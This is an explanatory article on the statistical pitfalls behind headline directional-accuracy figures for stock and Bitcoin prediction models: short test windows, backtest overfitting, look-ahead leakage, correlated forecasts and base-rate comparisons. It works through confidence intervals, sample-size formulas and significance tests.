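# Why directional-accuracy claims for market-prediction models are hard to trust: small samples, backtest overfitting and look-ahead leakage

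## What a directional-accuracy claim means and how it is produced

Researchers and companies that forecast stock and cryptocurrency prices often sum up a model's performance in one number, usually its directional accuracy, or hit rate. This is the share of forecasts that correctly predicted whether the price would rise or fall. A widely cited study of mood on Twitter reported 87.6 per cent for the daily moves of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies. *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (Baquero, 2026) documents that promoters of Bitcoin forecasting tools routinely post accuracies of 95 to 99 per cent on social media. Careful tests give much lower numbers, mostly between 50 and 57 per cent.

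Directional accuracy is simple to calculate, and the difficulty arises in the steps before the calculation. If a model forecasts the market's direction on 250 trading days and is right on 140 of them, its directional accuracy is 140/250, or 56 per cent.

### From posts to a forecast

Many of these models are sentiment-based forecasters, which predict prices from the tone of news or social-media text. *Stock Market Prediction Using Node Transformer Architecture Integrated with BERT Sentiment Analysis* (Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow the process from raw text to headline result. It covers twenty large US companies, including Apple, Walmart and Boeing, and reports a directional accuracy of 65 per cent one day ahead.

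They began by searching X, formerly Twitter, for each company's cashtag, the dollar sign and ticker symbol that users add to posts about a stock ($AAPL for Apple), and collected about 4.2 million posts from January 2007 to March 2025. They then cleaned the text, for instance by removing retweet markers and replacing links with a placeholder. To score the tone of the posts, they used BERT, a general-purpose language model. BERT has no built-in measure of market mood, so they trained it further on messages that financial experts had graded from −1 (strongly negative) to +1 (strongly positive). The adapted model outputs the probabilities that a post's tone is negative, neutral or positive, and the post's score is the positive probability minus the negative one. A post with 0.7 for positive and 0.1 for negative scores +0.6.

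Single posts are noisy, so the researchers used a daily score for each company and smoothed it over one, five and twenty days. If a company drew fewer than five posts on a day, they substituted the average of the preceding days. They then combined these three sentiment numbers with seventeen market numbers for the same company and day: prices, trading volume and eleven indicators computed from them, such as moving averages. A neural network takes about a year of these rows for all twenty companies and outputs a price for the next day. If that price is above today's, the forecast is "up".

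Other builders train a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list, instead of forecasting the price. Haroon (2026), in *Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion of Social Sentiment*, scored Reddit posts with a version of BERT adapted to financial text and trained a network to predict whether Bitcoin would be higher three or six hours later. Vuong and Gauch (2025), in *Predicting Stock Price Movement with LLM-Enhanced Tweet Emotion Analysis*, averaged the emotions in each day's tweets, combined them with that day's prices and forecast the next day's movement using three labels: a significant rise, a significant fall, or "stable" for anything between. Accuracy over three labels is not comparable with accuracy over two. Two-label definitions also differ, since Haroon counts an unchanged price as "down", whereas Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance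 Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, counts it as "up".

The meaning of a directional-accuracy figure depends heavily on when the forecast is made. Chen tested several models on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and the best of them, a logistic regression, reached 71 per cent over 800 trading days. The task was to predict whether the day's closing price would be higher than the previous day's close, and the inputs included the day's opening price. The overnight part of the move has already happened by the open, so the model is given part of the answer. Chen states explicitly that this is a same-day forecast, and 71 per cent is a fair score for that task, but quoting the figure without the timing changes the claim, because readers could mistake it for next-day accuracy.

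### Training, validation and test data

A model can fit the past very closely and still have no skill, so builders divide their data by date and give each part a different job. Al Ridhawi and colleagues divided theirs like this:

| Period | Dates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | January 1982 to December 2010 | The network adjusts its internal weights to fit these prices |
| Validation | January 2011 to December 2016 | The researchers compare versions and choose settings |
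| Test | January 2017 to March 2025 | The researchers measure the accuracy they report |

The test window is the period over which the reported figure is measured, here a little over eight years. The split between training and test data must keep the dates in order. Had the researchers shuffled the days at random, the network could have trained on a Wednesday and then "forecast" the Tuesday before it, with the outcome already reflected in Wednesday's prices. There can also be much less data than the dates suggest. Posts on X begin in 2007, so the network had only four years of sentiment to learn from, and the researchers set the sentiment inputs to zero for the twenty-five years before that.

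A result is out-of-sample if it comes from data that played no part in building or choosing the model, and in-sample otherwise. Training accuracy is in-sample. Validation accuracy is too, because the researchers picked the winning version by its score on the validation days. That selection inflates the winner's score, even though the model's weights were not fitted to those days.

A signal can look much stronger on the data used to select it than on new data. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on news and returns for S&P 500 companies from July 2024 to June 2025. They used the last two quarters of 2025 to select their signal, and kept the outcomes for January to July 2026 locked until they had fixed every step of the analysis. They measured skill by the information coefficient, the daily correlation across stocks between the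 model's scores and the actual moves, where zero means no relation. It was 0.055 and 0.065 in the two selection quarters, but 0.020 in the locked months, about two thirds lower and too small to distinguish confidently from zero.

Much of the published work doesn't include such a test. Baquero surveyed research on Bitcoin forecasting and judged that the vast majority of the hundreds of papers either report only in-sample results or choose their model using the full dataset.

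### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A backtest simulates how a model or trading rule would have done on past data. For the forecaster above, the simulation steps through the test window one day at a time, makes each forecast from the posts and prices available by then, and checks it against what the market did next. To judge a trading rule as well, it also buys when the forecast is "up", sells or stays out when it is "down", and tracks the resulting profit or loss.

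Traders usually grade that account by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns:

$$S = \frac{\bar{r} - r_f}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average return, $r_f$ is the return on a safe asset such as short-term government bills, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives a lower ratio to a strategy whose profits come with large swings. People usually state the ratio per year, so they multiply a daily figure by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. This works because the average return grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of time if daily returns are independent. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 0.04 per cent a day, with a standard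 deviation of 1 per cent, has a daily ratio of 0.04 and an annual one of about 0.63.

That would be a respectable result; the US stock market has had a Sharpe ratio somewhat under 0.5 over the long run. Dehkordi and colleagues found trading conditions with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 in their validation quarters, but those conditions failed on the locked months.

### Why the starting expectation is close to 50 per cent

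Suppose an index moves 0.7 per cent on a typical day, and its moves are the same size whether a model predicts their direction correctly or not. A trader who follows the model gains 0.7 per cent on each day it is right and loses 0.7 per cent on each day it is wrong. At 53 per cent accuracy, the average gain is 0.042 per cent a day, which compounds to about 11 per cent over a year before costs. At 65 per cent accuracy, the year's gain is about 70 per cent, and at 87.6 per cent the trader's money nearly quadruples.

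The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect public information. If traders could tell today that a share will probably rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, pushing the price up until the opportunity was gone. Tomorrow's move would then depend on news nobody has yet. Malkiel's (2003) classic statement of this view, in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, is that news is unpredictable by definition, so the price changes it causes must be unpredictable too. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that even a stable forecasting pattern will "self-destruct" once enough investors find it.

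Over the 800 days Chen examined, guessing at random got 49.9 per cent of directions right and repeating the previous day's direction got 50.3 per cent. Always saying "up" got 52.6 per cent, because share prices tend to rise. For Bitcoin, Baquero points to out-of-sample accuracies of around 57 per cent for the best predictor and near 50 per cent for most.

Dehkordi and colleagues also show how quickly prices adjust to news. They gave commercial models the news published before the market opened and compared the models' readings with that day's price changes. The readings correlated with the change from the previous close to the open (an information coefficient of 0.074 to 0.077) but had essentially no relation to the change from the open to the close. The models read the news correctly, but the price had already moved by the time anyone could trade on it at the open.

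Even knowing the news in advance helps less than one might expect in predicting the market's direction. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a wealth-management firm showed participants the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and let them bet on the market. They got the direction right 51.5 per cent of the time, and about 45 per cent of them lost money. The same headline can push prices either way. Strong job figures, for example, are good news in a weak economy but bad news when investors fear higher interest rates.

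### The evidence that some predictability is real

Still, a model's true accuracy need not be exactly 50 per cent. Malkiel, a defender of efficient markets, accepts that short-run price changes are not perfectly random and that successive moves in the same direction occur slightly more often than they would by chance. But he argues that these patterns are too small to be profitable after trading costs, and that many of them disappear after publication.

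Finance researchers have published many return predictors, which are characteristics used to sort shares into a group to buy and a group to sell short. If these predictors were all statistical accidents, their returns should vanish after the original sample period. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) finds that 74% of the monthly return in the original samples remained over the following three years. This is good evidence of real predictability, but it concerns monthly returns on large portfolios, which is very different from predicting whether one index will rise or fall tomorrow.

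Dameron, in *Getting an Edge in today's Financial Markets is Possible*, summarises a study by Leland Farmer, Lawrence Schmidt and Allan Timmermann that found short "pockets" of predictability in the US stock market between long stretches with little or none. In a replication, *Pockets of Predictability*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) found that the code for deciding whether the market was in a pocket on a given date used data from after that date, and that fixing this undid most of the conclusions. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, admitted the error but reported that their main findings return if they first shrink the forecasts towards zero.

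In *The Devil in the Details*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) ran 19,440 variants of the repaired method, changing nine design choices that had looked minor. By the usual standard of statistical significance, most variants did no better than a forecast equal to the historical average return. For 1990 to 2016, a trading cost of 0.1 per cent removed any significant excess profit. Pockets may well exist, but it looks doubtful that anyone could have recognised one in time to use it, at least in recent decades.

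For Bitcoin, Baquero finds that some models beat a random walk at daily frequency, but the advantage does not extend to hourly or monthly forecasts and may disappear after trading costs. Haroon's hours-ahead results are consistent with this. On the three-hour task, the model scored 0.508 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect ranking.

The boldest recent claim to the contrary comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), which reports persistent daily excess returns from an AI agent in 2025 and 2026 and argues that such systems process information in ways earlier technology could not. That may be true, and AI has improved so quickly that old failures are weak evidence about new systems. But the record covers at most two calendar years, and the locked test by Dehkordi and colleagues from the same period found no profit from trading after the open. A reasonable starting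 estimate of a daily forecast's accuracy is therefore 50 per cent, or the score from always predicting "up", plus perhaps a few percentage points. A claim well above that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

### How the figure can mislead

A reported accuracy can exceed a model's real skill for several reasons, and they often occur together:

- A test window of a few weeks or months contains so few forecasts that a model with no skill can score well above 50 per cent by luck.
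- The score may be no better than that of a baseline, a simple forecast such as "always up", and even a model that beats the baseline can lose money on a few large moves or on trading costs, which half the trading tests audited in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) leave out.
- Someone who tries many versions on the same past data and reports the best one is partly reporting luck, a fault known as backtest overfitting.
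- Look-ahead leakage, the use in a backtest of information that was not available when the forecast would have been made, lets a model score on answers it already has.
- A language model may have read about the test period during its training, in which case a high score can reflect memory.

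## How little a short test window can show

The arithmetic of coin tosses shows how far luck can move the score of a short test. Suppose a model's forecasts are right with probability $p$, its true accuracy, and each forecast is independent of the others. Score a correct forecast 1 and a wrong one 0. The variance of a single score, its average squared distance from $p$, is $p(1-p)$. Over $n$ independent forecasts the variances add up to $np(1-p)$, and turning the number of hits into a share divides this by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical gap between the accuracy a test reports and the true accuracy:

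$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model with no skill has $p = 0.5$, so the standard error of its measured accuracy over $n$ trading days is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. About 95 per cent of tests give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. That margin is 9.8 percentage points for 100 days, 6.2 for 250 and 3.1 for 1,000. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many days.

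A model that guesses at random scores 55 per cent or more in 18 per cent of 100-day tests, but in fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-day tests. In 20-day tests, which cover about a month of trading, it scores 60 per cent or more a quarter of the time. The Twitter mood study's 87.6 per cent accuracy comes from a test of only 15 days.

### Confidence intervals for small samples

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in 95 per cent of tests. The textbook method takes the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a model that was right on 140 of 250 days, this gives 49.8 to 62.2 per cent, so a true accuracy of 50 per cent is just inside the range.

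The textbook confidence interval works poorly in small samples. The true accuracy $p$ is unknown, so the method estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy, and a lucky score both shifts the interval and makes it too narrow. For 9 correct forecasts out of 10, the 95 per cent interval runs from 71 to 109 per cent. For 10 out of 10, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

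Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often these supposed 95 per cent intervals contain the true value. When the true value is 50 per cent, they do so 88.2 per cent of the time for 15 trials and 91.9 per cent for 40. The rate can also fall as trials are added, from 95.1 per cent at 17 trials to 90.4 per cent at 18, because hits come only in whole numbers.

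For 40 trials or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a close relative of it. The Wilson interval considers every possible value of $p$, works out the standard error which that value implies, and keeps the values that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed score. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

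where $\hat{p}$ is the observed accuracy and $z = 1.96$. For 9 out of 10 the interval is 60 to 98 per cent. It never runs past 100 per cent, and its centre lies closer to 50 per cent than the observed score does, which partly corrects for luck. With 140 out of 250 the result is 49.8 to 62.0 per cent, almost the same as the textbook interval, so the choice matters mainly for tests of a few dozen forecasts.

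### How many days a real edge takes to show

The same arithmetic gives the length of test needed to detect a given level of skill. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of passing a model with no skill and want an 80 per cent chance, called the power of the test, of passing a model with that level of skill. The test is one-sided because only scores above 50 per cent count in the model's favour.

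To pass, a model must beat 50 per cent by 1.645 standard errors, which a random guesser does 5 per cent of the time. For a model with true accuracy $p_1$ to clear that bar 80 per cent of the time, the bar must lie 0.84 standard errors below $p_1$. The model's edge, $p_1 - 0.5$, has to cover both distances. Solving for $n$ gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook that was written for factory defect rates:

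$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For a true accuracy of 55 per cent, the numerator is about 1.24 and the denominator is 0.05. The ratio is about 24.8, and its square is a little under 620.

| True accuracy | Independent daily forecasts needed | Time for shares (252 days a year) | Time for Bitcoin (365 days a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 | 7 months | 5 months |
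| 55% | about 620 | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 53% | about 1,700 | 7 years | 5 years |
| 52% | about 3,900 | 15 years | 11 years |

Careful tests mostly find small edges, so the lower rows usually apply. Testing a model that is right 51 per cent of the time would take about 15,500 days, or 61 years of share trading. These figures assume that a model without skill scores 50 per cent, which is not always the right baseline.

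A model must score a little over 55 per cent to pass a one-year test, and a model with a true accuracy of 53 per cent does so only about one time in four. If its builder publishes only after a pass, the published edge over 50 per cent will be at least 5 points when the real one is 3.

A model that passes a test at the 5 per cent level can also have much more than a 5 per cent chance of having no skill. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a true accuracy of 55 per cent and the other 900 are guessing. In a 250-day test, about 47 of the skilled models and 45 of the guessers would pass, so nearly half of the passing models would have no skill. The one-in-ten share of skilled models is an assumption, but if the real share is lower, the proportion of lucky passes is higher.

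Very large edges are easy to separate from luck. A random guesser gets ten out of ten calls right only once in 1,024 tries on average, so a few weeks of results could rule out luck for a model as accurate as the promoters of some Bitcoin tools claim.

### Many stocks on the same day

Forecasting many stocks shortens the wait less than the number of forecasts suggests, because stocks tend to rise and fall together. If a model calls most of them "up" on a day when the whole market falls, it is wrong on most of them. A model that covers 100 stocks makes 25,000 forecasts in a 250-day year, and the simple formula gives a margin of only 0.6 points. But that formula treats every forecast as independent, so it can understate the uncertainty.

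Let $r$ be the correlation between any two hits on the same day, where a hit is 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of the day's average hit rate is then larger than the variance for independent forecasts by a factor of $1 + (n-1)r$. Dividing the count by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent forecasts that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

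With 100 stocks and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives $100/30.7$, or about 3 independent results a day. The year's 25,000 forecasts therefore count as about 810 independent ones, and the true margin of error is 3.4 points. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) derives the same formula for pricing experiments, where results from shops in different areas are also correlated.

Adding more stocks soon helps very little, because the effective number approaches $1/r$ as $n$ grows. For a correlation of 0.3, that limit is 3.3, so 500 stocks are hardly better than 100. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how people rate AI answers, makes the point that the number of observations needed grows without limit as the target effective number approaches that ceiling.

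It's better to estimate $r$ from the hits themselves than to use the correlation between returns, because yes-or-no outcomes are less correlated than the quantities behind them. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports simulations in which scores with a correlation of 0.6 gave a correlation of only 0.32 between the events of passing a high threshold. If returns follow a normal distribution, a correlation of about 0.45 between two stocks' returns produces a correlation of 0.3 between their up-or-down moves. The correlation between hits also depends on the forecasts. If a model calls half its stocks "up" and half "down", then when the market jumps it is right on one half and wrong on the other, so its hits may be nearly uncorrelated overall.

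Investors face a similar problem when they count their positions. Polakow and Gebbie (2006), in *How Many Independent Bets Are There?*, used statistical methods to estimate how many independent bets a market offers, instead of assuming that each share is a separate bet.

The usual remedy is to cluster by date. The tester calculates the share of correct forecasts for each day, then divides the standard deviation of those daily shares by the square root of the number of days to get the standard error. This needs no estimate of $r$. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, recommends a similar approach for repeated measurements on the same people. In its example, 600 rows of data, 20 from each person, with a correlation of 0.6, carry about as much information as 48 independent rows. According to the guide, the number of people is the safer measure of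 sample size because researchers rarely know the correlation precisely. The equivalent for a stock forecaster is the number of days.

Accounting for clustering can also rule out luck. The test by Al Ridhawi and colleagues ran for roughly 2,070 trading days. Even if their twenty companies together count as only one result a day, the margin of error is about 2 points, far too small to explain a score of 65 per cent. Either the model has remarkable skill or something other than a small sample raised the score.

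### Forecasts over overlapping periods

Some models forecast every day whether the price will be higher in 20 trading days. Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts then share 19 of their 20 daily price changes, so if the model predicts the same direction both days, the two forecasts will usually be right or wrong together. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) gives the exact correlation between the average returns of two overlapping windows as $(W-h)/W$, where each window is $W$ periods long and one starts $h$ periods after the other. For 20-day windows one day apart, it is 0.95. This correlation exists even when nobody can predict the next day's return, so a long run of correct forecasts may reflect a single lucky one.

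A year of daily forecasts, each looking 20 trading days ahead, produces about 250 results but covers only 12 separate 20-day periods. If the model keeps predicting gains for months at a time, the evidence is much closer to that of 12 independent results than 250. Longer horizons leave even fewer separate periods, with only ten one-year periods in a decade.

Haroon's Bitcoin test shows the effect on a smaller scale. It covered 1,345 hourly forecasts of the price three or six hours ahead, from July to September 2025. The four main models scored between 48 and 53 per cent. The best scored 52.8 per cent on the six-hour task, which would be just outside the 2.7-point margin of error around 50 per cent if the forecasts were independent. But the forecasts overlap, and three months contain at most 368 separate six-hour periods, which raises the margin to about 5 points. Haroon also describes the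 proposed model's ranking score of 0.508 as a measurable improvement over random. That improvement is 0.008, while the standard error would be about 0.016 even if the hours were independent.

The simplest remedy is to use non-overlapping periods, which for a 20-day horizon means keeping one forecast in every 20. This discards some information but makes the ordinary formulas reasonable again.

The block bootstrap keeps all the forecasts. The tester cuts the record into blocks of consecutive days, draws blocks at random with replacement until they reach the original length, and calculates the accuracy of the new record. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of accuracies, and the middle 95 per cent of them form the interval. Keeping each block intact preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring days. The blocks should be at least as long as the forecast horizon, and all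 the stocks for a given day should stay together. The method can't make up for a short record. For example, a 60-day test of 20-day forecasts has only three separate blocks.

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) tests whether a model's inputs matter. The researchers kept the actual stock returns fixed and replaced the model's inputs with randomly chosen blocks of inputs from other dates, repeating this 100 times. The real model's Sharpe ratio was at the 33rd percentile, so about two thirds of the models with scrambled inputs had higher ones.

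Researchers can correct for several kinds of dependence at once. In *Accounting for News*, Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026) studied 406,000 company-days on which US firms filed news with the regulator. Their standard errors allow for repeated observations of the same firm, shocks that hit many firms on the same or nearby days, and overlapping outcome periods. The simple formula would have treated all 406,000 as independent observations.

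### One kind of market

The calculations so far assume that a model's true accuracy stays the same. But markets go through regimes, long stretches in which prices mostly rise, mostly fall or drift sideways, and a model can be accurate in one and inaccurate in another. A confidence interval calculated from a rising market describes the model's accuracy only in that market and doesn't account for how accuracy might change when the market turns.

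Taylor (2026), in *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model*, found that the accuracy of one trading signal varied widely with the test period. The paper tested a set of rules popular with amateur traders on contracts on the NASDAQ-100, an index dominated by technology companies. The rules predict a fall when the price briefly breaks above its overnight range and then drops back, and a rise after a brief break below the range. The "fall" signal was right 59 per cent of the time in 2022, when the market was falling, but only 30 to 37 per cent of the time in 2023 to 2025, as the market recovered.

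Taylor then sorted the signals by whether the market was trending up or down, and calculated Wilson intervals:

| Signal | Market trend | Days | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Up | 112 | 61.6% | 52.4–70.1% |
| Rise | Down | 71 | 29.6% | 20.3–41.0% |
| Fall | Down | 72 | 70.8% | 59.5–80.0% |
| Fall | Up | 153 | 24.8% | 18.6–32.2% |

Both signals did well when they agreed with the trend and badly when they went against it, so Taylor concludes that they carried no information beyond the trend. Someone who had tested only the "fall" signal in 2022 would have had little reason to suspect this. The full trading strategy had an even smaller sample, because its rules produced only six trades in 1,140 trading days. Three were winners, and the Wilson interval for the win rate runs from 19 to 81 per cent.

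Baquero proposes testing Bitcoin models on at least three non-overlapping periods, covering a rising, a falling and a sideways market. The survey found only one study that had done so for forecasts one to six months ahead, Baquero's own preprint with Daniel Tinoco. It used five periods between 2016 and 2026, and no model reliably beat a forecast that the price would stay the same. Even with three periods, a random guesser has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring above 50 per cent in all of them, so each period must also be long enough to help distinguish skill from luck.

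A test window chosen after seeing the results is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance. If a trading year is divided into twelve 20-day stretches, a random guesser has about an even chance of scoring 70 per cent or better in at least one of them. A promoter could truthfully report the score from that stretch alone, and would find such a stretch more often if free to choose the start date too. Haroon lists small, hand-picked windows in steadily trending markets among the usual reasons for very high scores in cryptocurrency papers.

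### When a test cannot tell

A poor score in a short test does not show that a model lacks skill. A model that is truly right 55 per cent of the time will score 50 per cent or less in about 18 per cent of 100-day tests. Short tests also make it hard to rank models. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), many of the gaps between the top-ranked models were about as large as the noise in the test window, so the ranking might change with a longer one.

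*Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026), which compares long-range forecasts of the Bitcoin price, has only 11 yearly forecasts for each horizon. Some comparisons between models gave p-values between 0.04 and 0.07, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. The paper warns that the results above the cut-off may reflect the small sample, and advises readers to look at the size of the differences and their confidence intervals as well as the p-values.

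*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) describes a stock forecaster built by further training a general-purpose forecasting model from Google. An early version scored 77.8 per cent for directional accuracy, but on only about 45 test windows. Even if those windows were independent, the confidence interval would run from roughly 64 to 87 per cent. The score did not reproduce on the full set of stocks, where a recreated version got 62.6 per cent on forecasts 128 trading days ahead.

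Cheung then ran a stricter test with non-overlapping windows and compared the model with "always up". The standard test for this uses only the windows where exactly one of the two forecasters was right. At the 128-day horizon, some test periods had just five of these. Five fair coin flips all land the same way one time in sixteen, or 6.25 per cent, so even five wins out of five would not have been significant at the 5 per cent level. Cheung did not claim a significant difference in either direction at that horizon.

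## What the accuracy must be compared with: base rates, size of moves and trading costs

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that a model without skill scores 50 per cent, but such a model can score higher if it tends to predict the direction the market happened to go. If an index rose on 57 per cent of the test days, predicting "up" every day would have scored 57 per cent. Over a 250-day year, that is enough to pass a test against a coin toss, which requires a little over 55 per cent. An index that rises on 53 per cent of days in the long run will, by luck, rise on 57 per cent or more of them in about one year in ten.

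### "Always up" as a competitor

*Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?* (Sarkar, 2026) reports an "always up" baseline in the same table as its models. The task was to forecast the return on Apple shares over the next five trading days, from 409 starting dates between May 2024 and December 2025. The baseline forecast the average return in the training data for every date. That average was positive, so the baseline always predicted a rise, which amounts to buying the share and holding it.

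| Model | Directional accuracy | Yearly Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training average ("always up") | 57.2% | 0.99 |
| Ridge regression, a linear model with restrained weights | 57.9% | 0.97 |
| XGBoost, a combination of many decision trees | 52.4% | 0.32 |
| Adaptive Financial Transformer, a neural network meant to adjust to market conditions | 51.9% | 0.28 |
| Ordinary transformer network | 47.8% | −0.35 |

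Only ridge regression beat the base rate of 57.2 per cent, and only by 0.7 points, although three of the four models appear to have some skill when compared with 50 per cent. That lead is about three dates out of 409, and the five-day periods overlap, so the sample contains only some 80 separate ones. Ridge regression also earned slightly less for its risk than holding the share.

The baseline has to be one that somebody could have chosen before the test period. "Always up" qualifies for shares, because they have tended to rise for as long as there are records. If prices fell on 55 per cent of days in the test period, "always down" would have scored 55 per cent, but nobody could have known at the start to choose it. Sarkar's baseline meets the requirement because its forecast comes only from the training years.

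The problem gets worse when the event is rare. *Forecasting Economically Significant Bitcoin Moves* (2026) trains a model to predict whether Bitcoin will move by more than 5 per cent within seven days, a threshold meant to leave a margin over trading costs. It warns that plain accuracy is misleading on such unbalanced data. If a move of that size follows one day in five, a model that always answers "no" is right 80 per cent of the time but never predicts a move. For a task like this, it is more useful to know what share of the forecast moves happened and what share of the actual moves the model caught.

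### Chance agreement and the Pesaran–Timmermann test

Most models are neither coin tosses nor stuck on "up". They forecast "up" on some share of days, and their score by luck depends on that share. Let $P_x$ be the share of days on which the model forecasts a rise and $P_y$ the share on which the market rises. If the forecasts have nothing to do with the outcomes, both are "up" on $P_xP_y$ of the days and both are "down" on $(1-P_x)(1-P_y)$ of them. The expected hit rate of a model without skill is therefore

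$$P^* = P_xP_y + (1-P_x)(1-P_y)$$

If a model forecast "up" on 80 per cent of all days in the market that rose on 57 per cent of them, its chance score would be $0.8 \times 0.57 + 0.2 \times 0.43$, or 54.2 per cent. The formula is equivalent to $0.5 + 2(P_x - 0.5)(P_y - 0.5)$, so the chance score is above 50 per cent when the model and the market lean the same way and below it when they lean in opposite directions. Had the market risen on only 43 per cent of days, the same model would have scored 45.8 per cent by chance, and an actual score of 50 per cent would have been mild evidence in its favour.

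Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann built a significance test on this idea in 1992. It compares the observed hit rate $\hat{P}$ with the chance score:

$$S = \frac{\hat{P} - P^*}{\sqrt{V(\hat{P}) - V(P^*)}}$$

The two variances, for $n$ independent forecasts, are

$$V(\hat{P}) = \frac{P^*(1-P^*)}{n}$$

$$V(P^*) = \frac{(2P_y-1)^2P_x(1-P_x) + (2P_x-1)^2P_y(1-P_y)}{n} + \frac{4P_xP_y(1-P_x)(1-P_y)}{n^2}$$

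The formula subtracts the second variance because the tester estimates the chance score from the same days as the hit rate. Some of the luck in the hit rate comes from how often the market rose, which also affects the chance score, so the subtraction removes that shared part. If the forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, $S$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution, and a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test.

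Suppose the market rose on 114 of 200 test days. The model forecast "up" 160 times and was right 95 times, and forecast "down" 40 times and was right 21 times, for a total of 116 hits, or 58 per cent. A random guesser would do as well only about once in 70 tries. But the chance score is 54.2 per cent, the square root in the formula is 2.8 points, and $S$ is 1.36, so an unskilled model that forecast "up" as often would do as well about one time in eleven.

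The test can't assess "always up", because for $P_x = 1$ the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. A model can also pass the test without being worth following. Suppose the market rose on 57 per cent of days over a long period, and a model forecast "up" on half of the days and was right 55 per cent of the time. Its chance score is 50 per cent, so with enough days it passes easily. Its forecasts contain some information, because the market rose on 62 per cent of the days it marked "up" and on only 52 per cent of those it marked "down". But a trader who sold short on the "down" days would still have lost on more than half of them, and "always up" would have been right 57 per cent of the time, two points more than the model.

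### Comparing two forecasters

For a direct comparison the usual tool is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The tester first chooses a loss, a number for how bad each forecast was. The squared error is the common choice for forecasts of prices or returns; for directions the loss can be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. For each date, $d_t$ is the loss of one forecaster minus the loss of the other. If the two are equally good, these differences average zero in the long run, and the test measures how far the observed average $\bar{d}$ is from zero:

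$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ days earlier, and $h$ is the number of days ahead that the models forecast. The covariances account for the overlap between neighbouring forecasts. For one-day forecasts the sum is zero, which leaves the ordinary formula for the average of independent numbers.

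In the 200-day example, the model and "always up" disagreed only on the 40 days when the model forecast a fall. The model was right on 21 of them and "always up" on 19, so the model's 58 per cent accuracy is higher by only two days in 200, or one percentage point. The standard error of that difference is 3.2 points and the test statistic is 0.3, so there is no sign that one is better than the other.

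Sarkar ran the test on squared errors, with a forecast of zero return as the benchmark. Ridge regression was indistinguishable from the benchmark ($p = 0.85$). Two neural networks, an LSTM and a model called DLinear, were significantly worse than it ($p = 0.016$ and $p = 0.009$). A "significant difference from the baseline" therefore counts in a model's favor only if the model had the smaller error.

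The choice of benchmark also matters. Baquero describes a study of Bitcoin returns by Wei and colleagues in which XGBoost beat the best of 295 linear models in Diebold–Mariano tests, but the researchers never compared it with a forecast of no change. Another study, by Kim and colleagues, forecast the direction of Bitcoin's daily moves and compared the resulting strategy's worst loss with that of the S&P 500. A Bitcoin strategy can beat or lose to a share index for reasons unrelated to forecasting Bitcoin.

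### Why 99 per cent accuracy on prices means little

The claims of 95 to 99 per cent for Bitcoin tools mostly come from a different measure that borrows the same word. One set of posts from April 2026 that Baquero collected advertised between 95.8 and 99.91 per cent. According to the survey, such figures invariably come from the average percentage error on the price itself, measured in-sample or in a short-horizon backtest. The promoter subtracts that error from 100:

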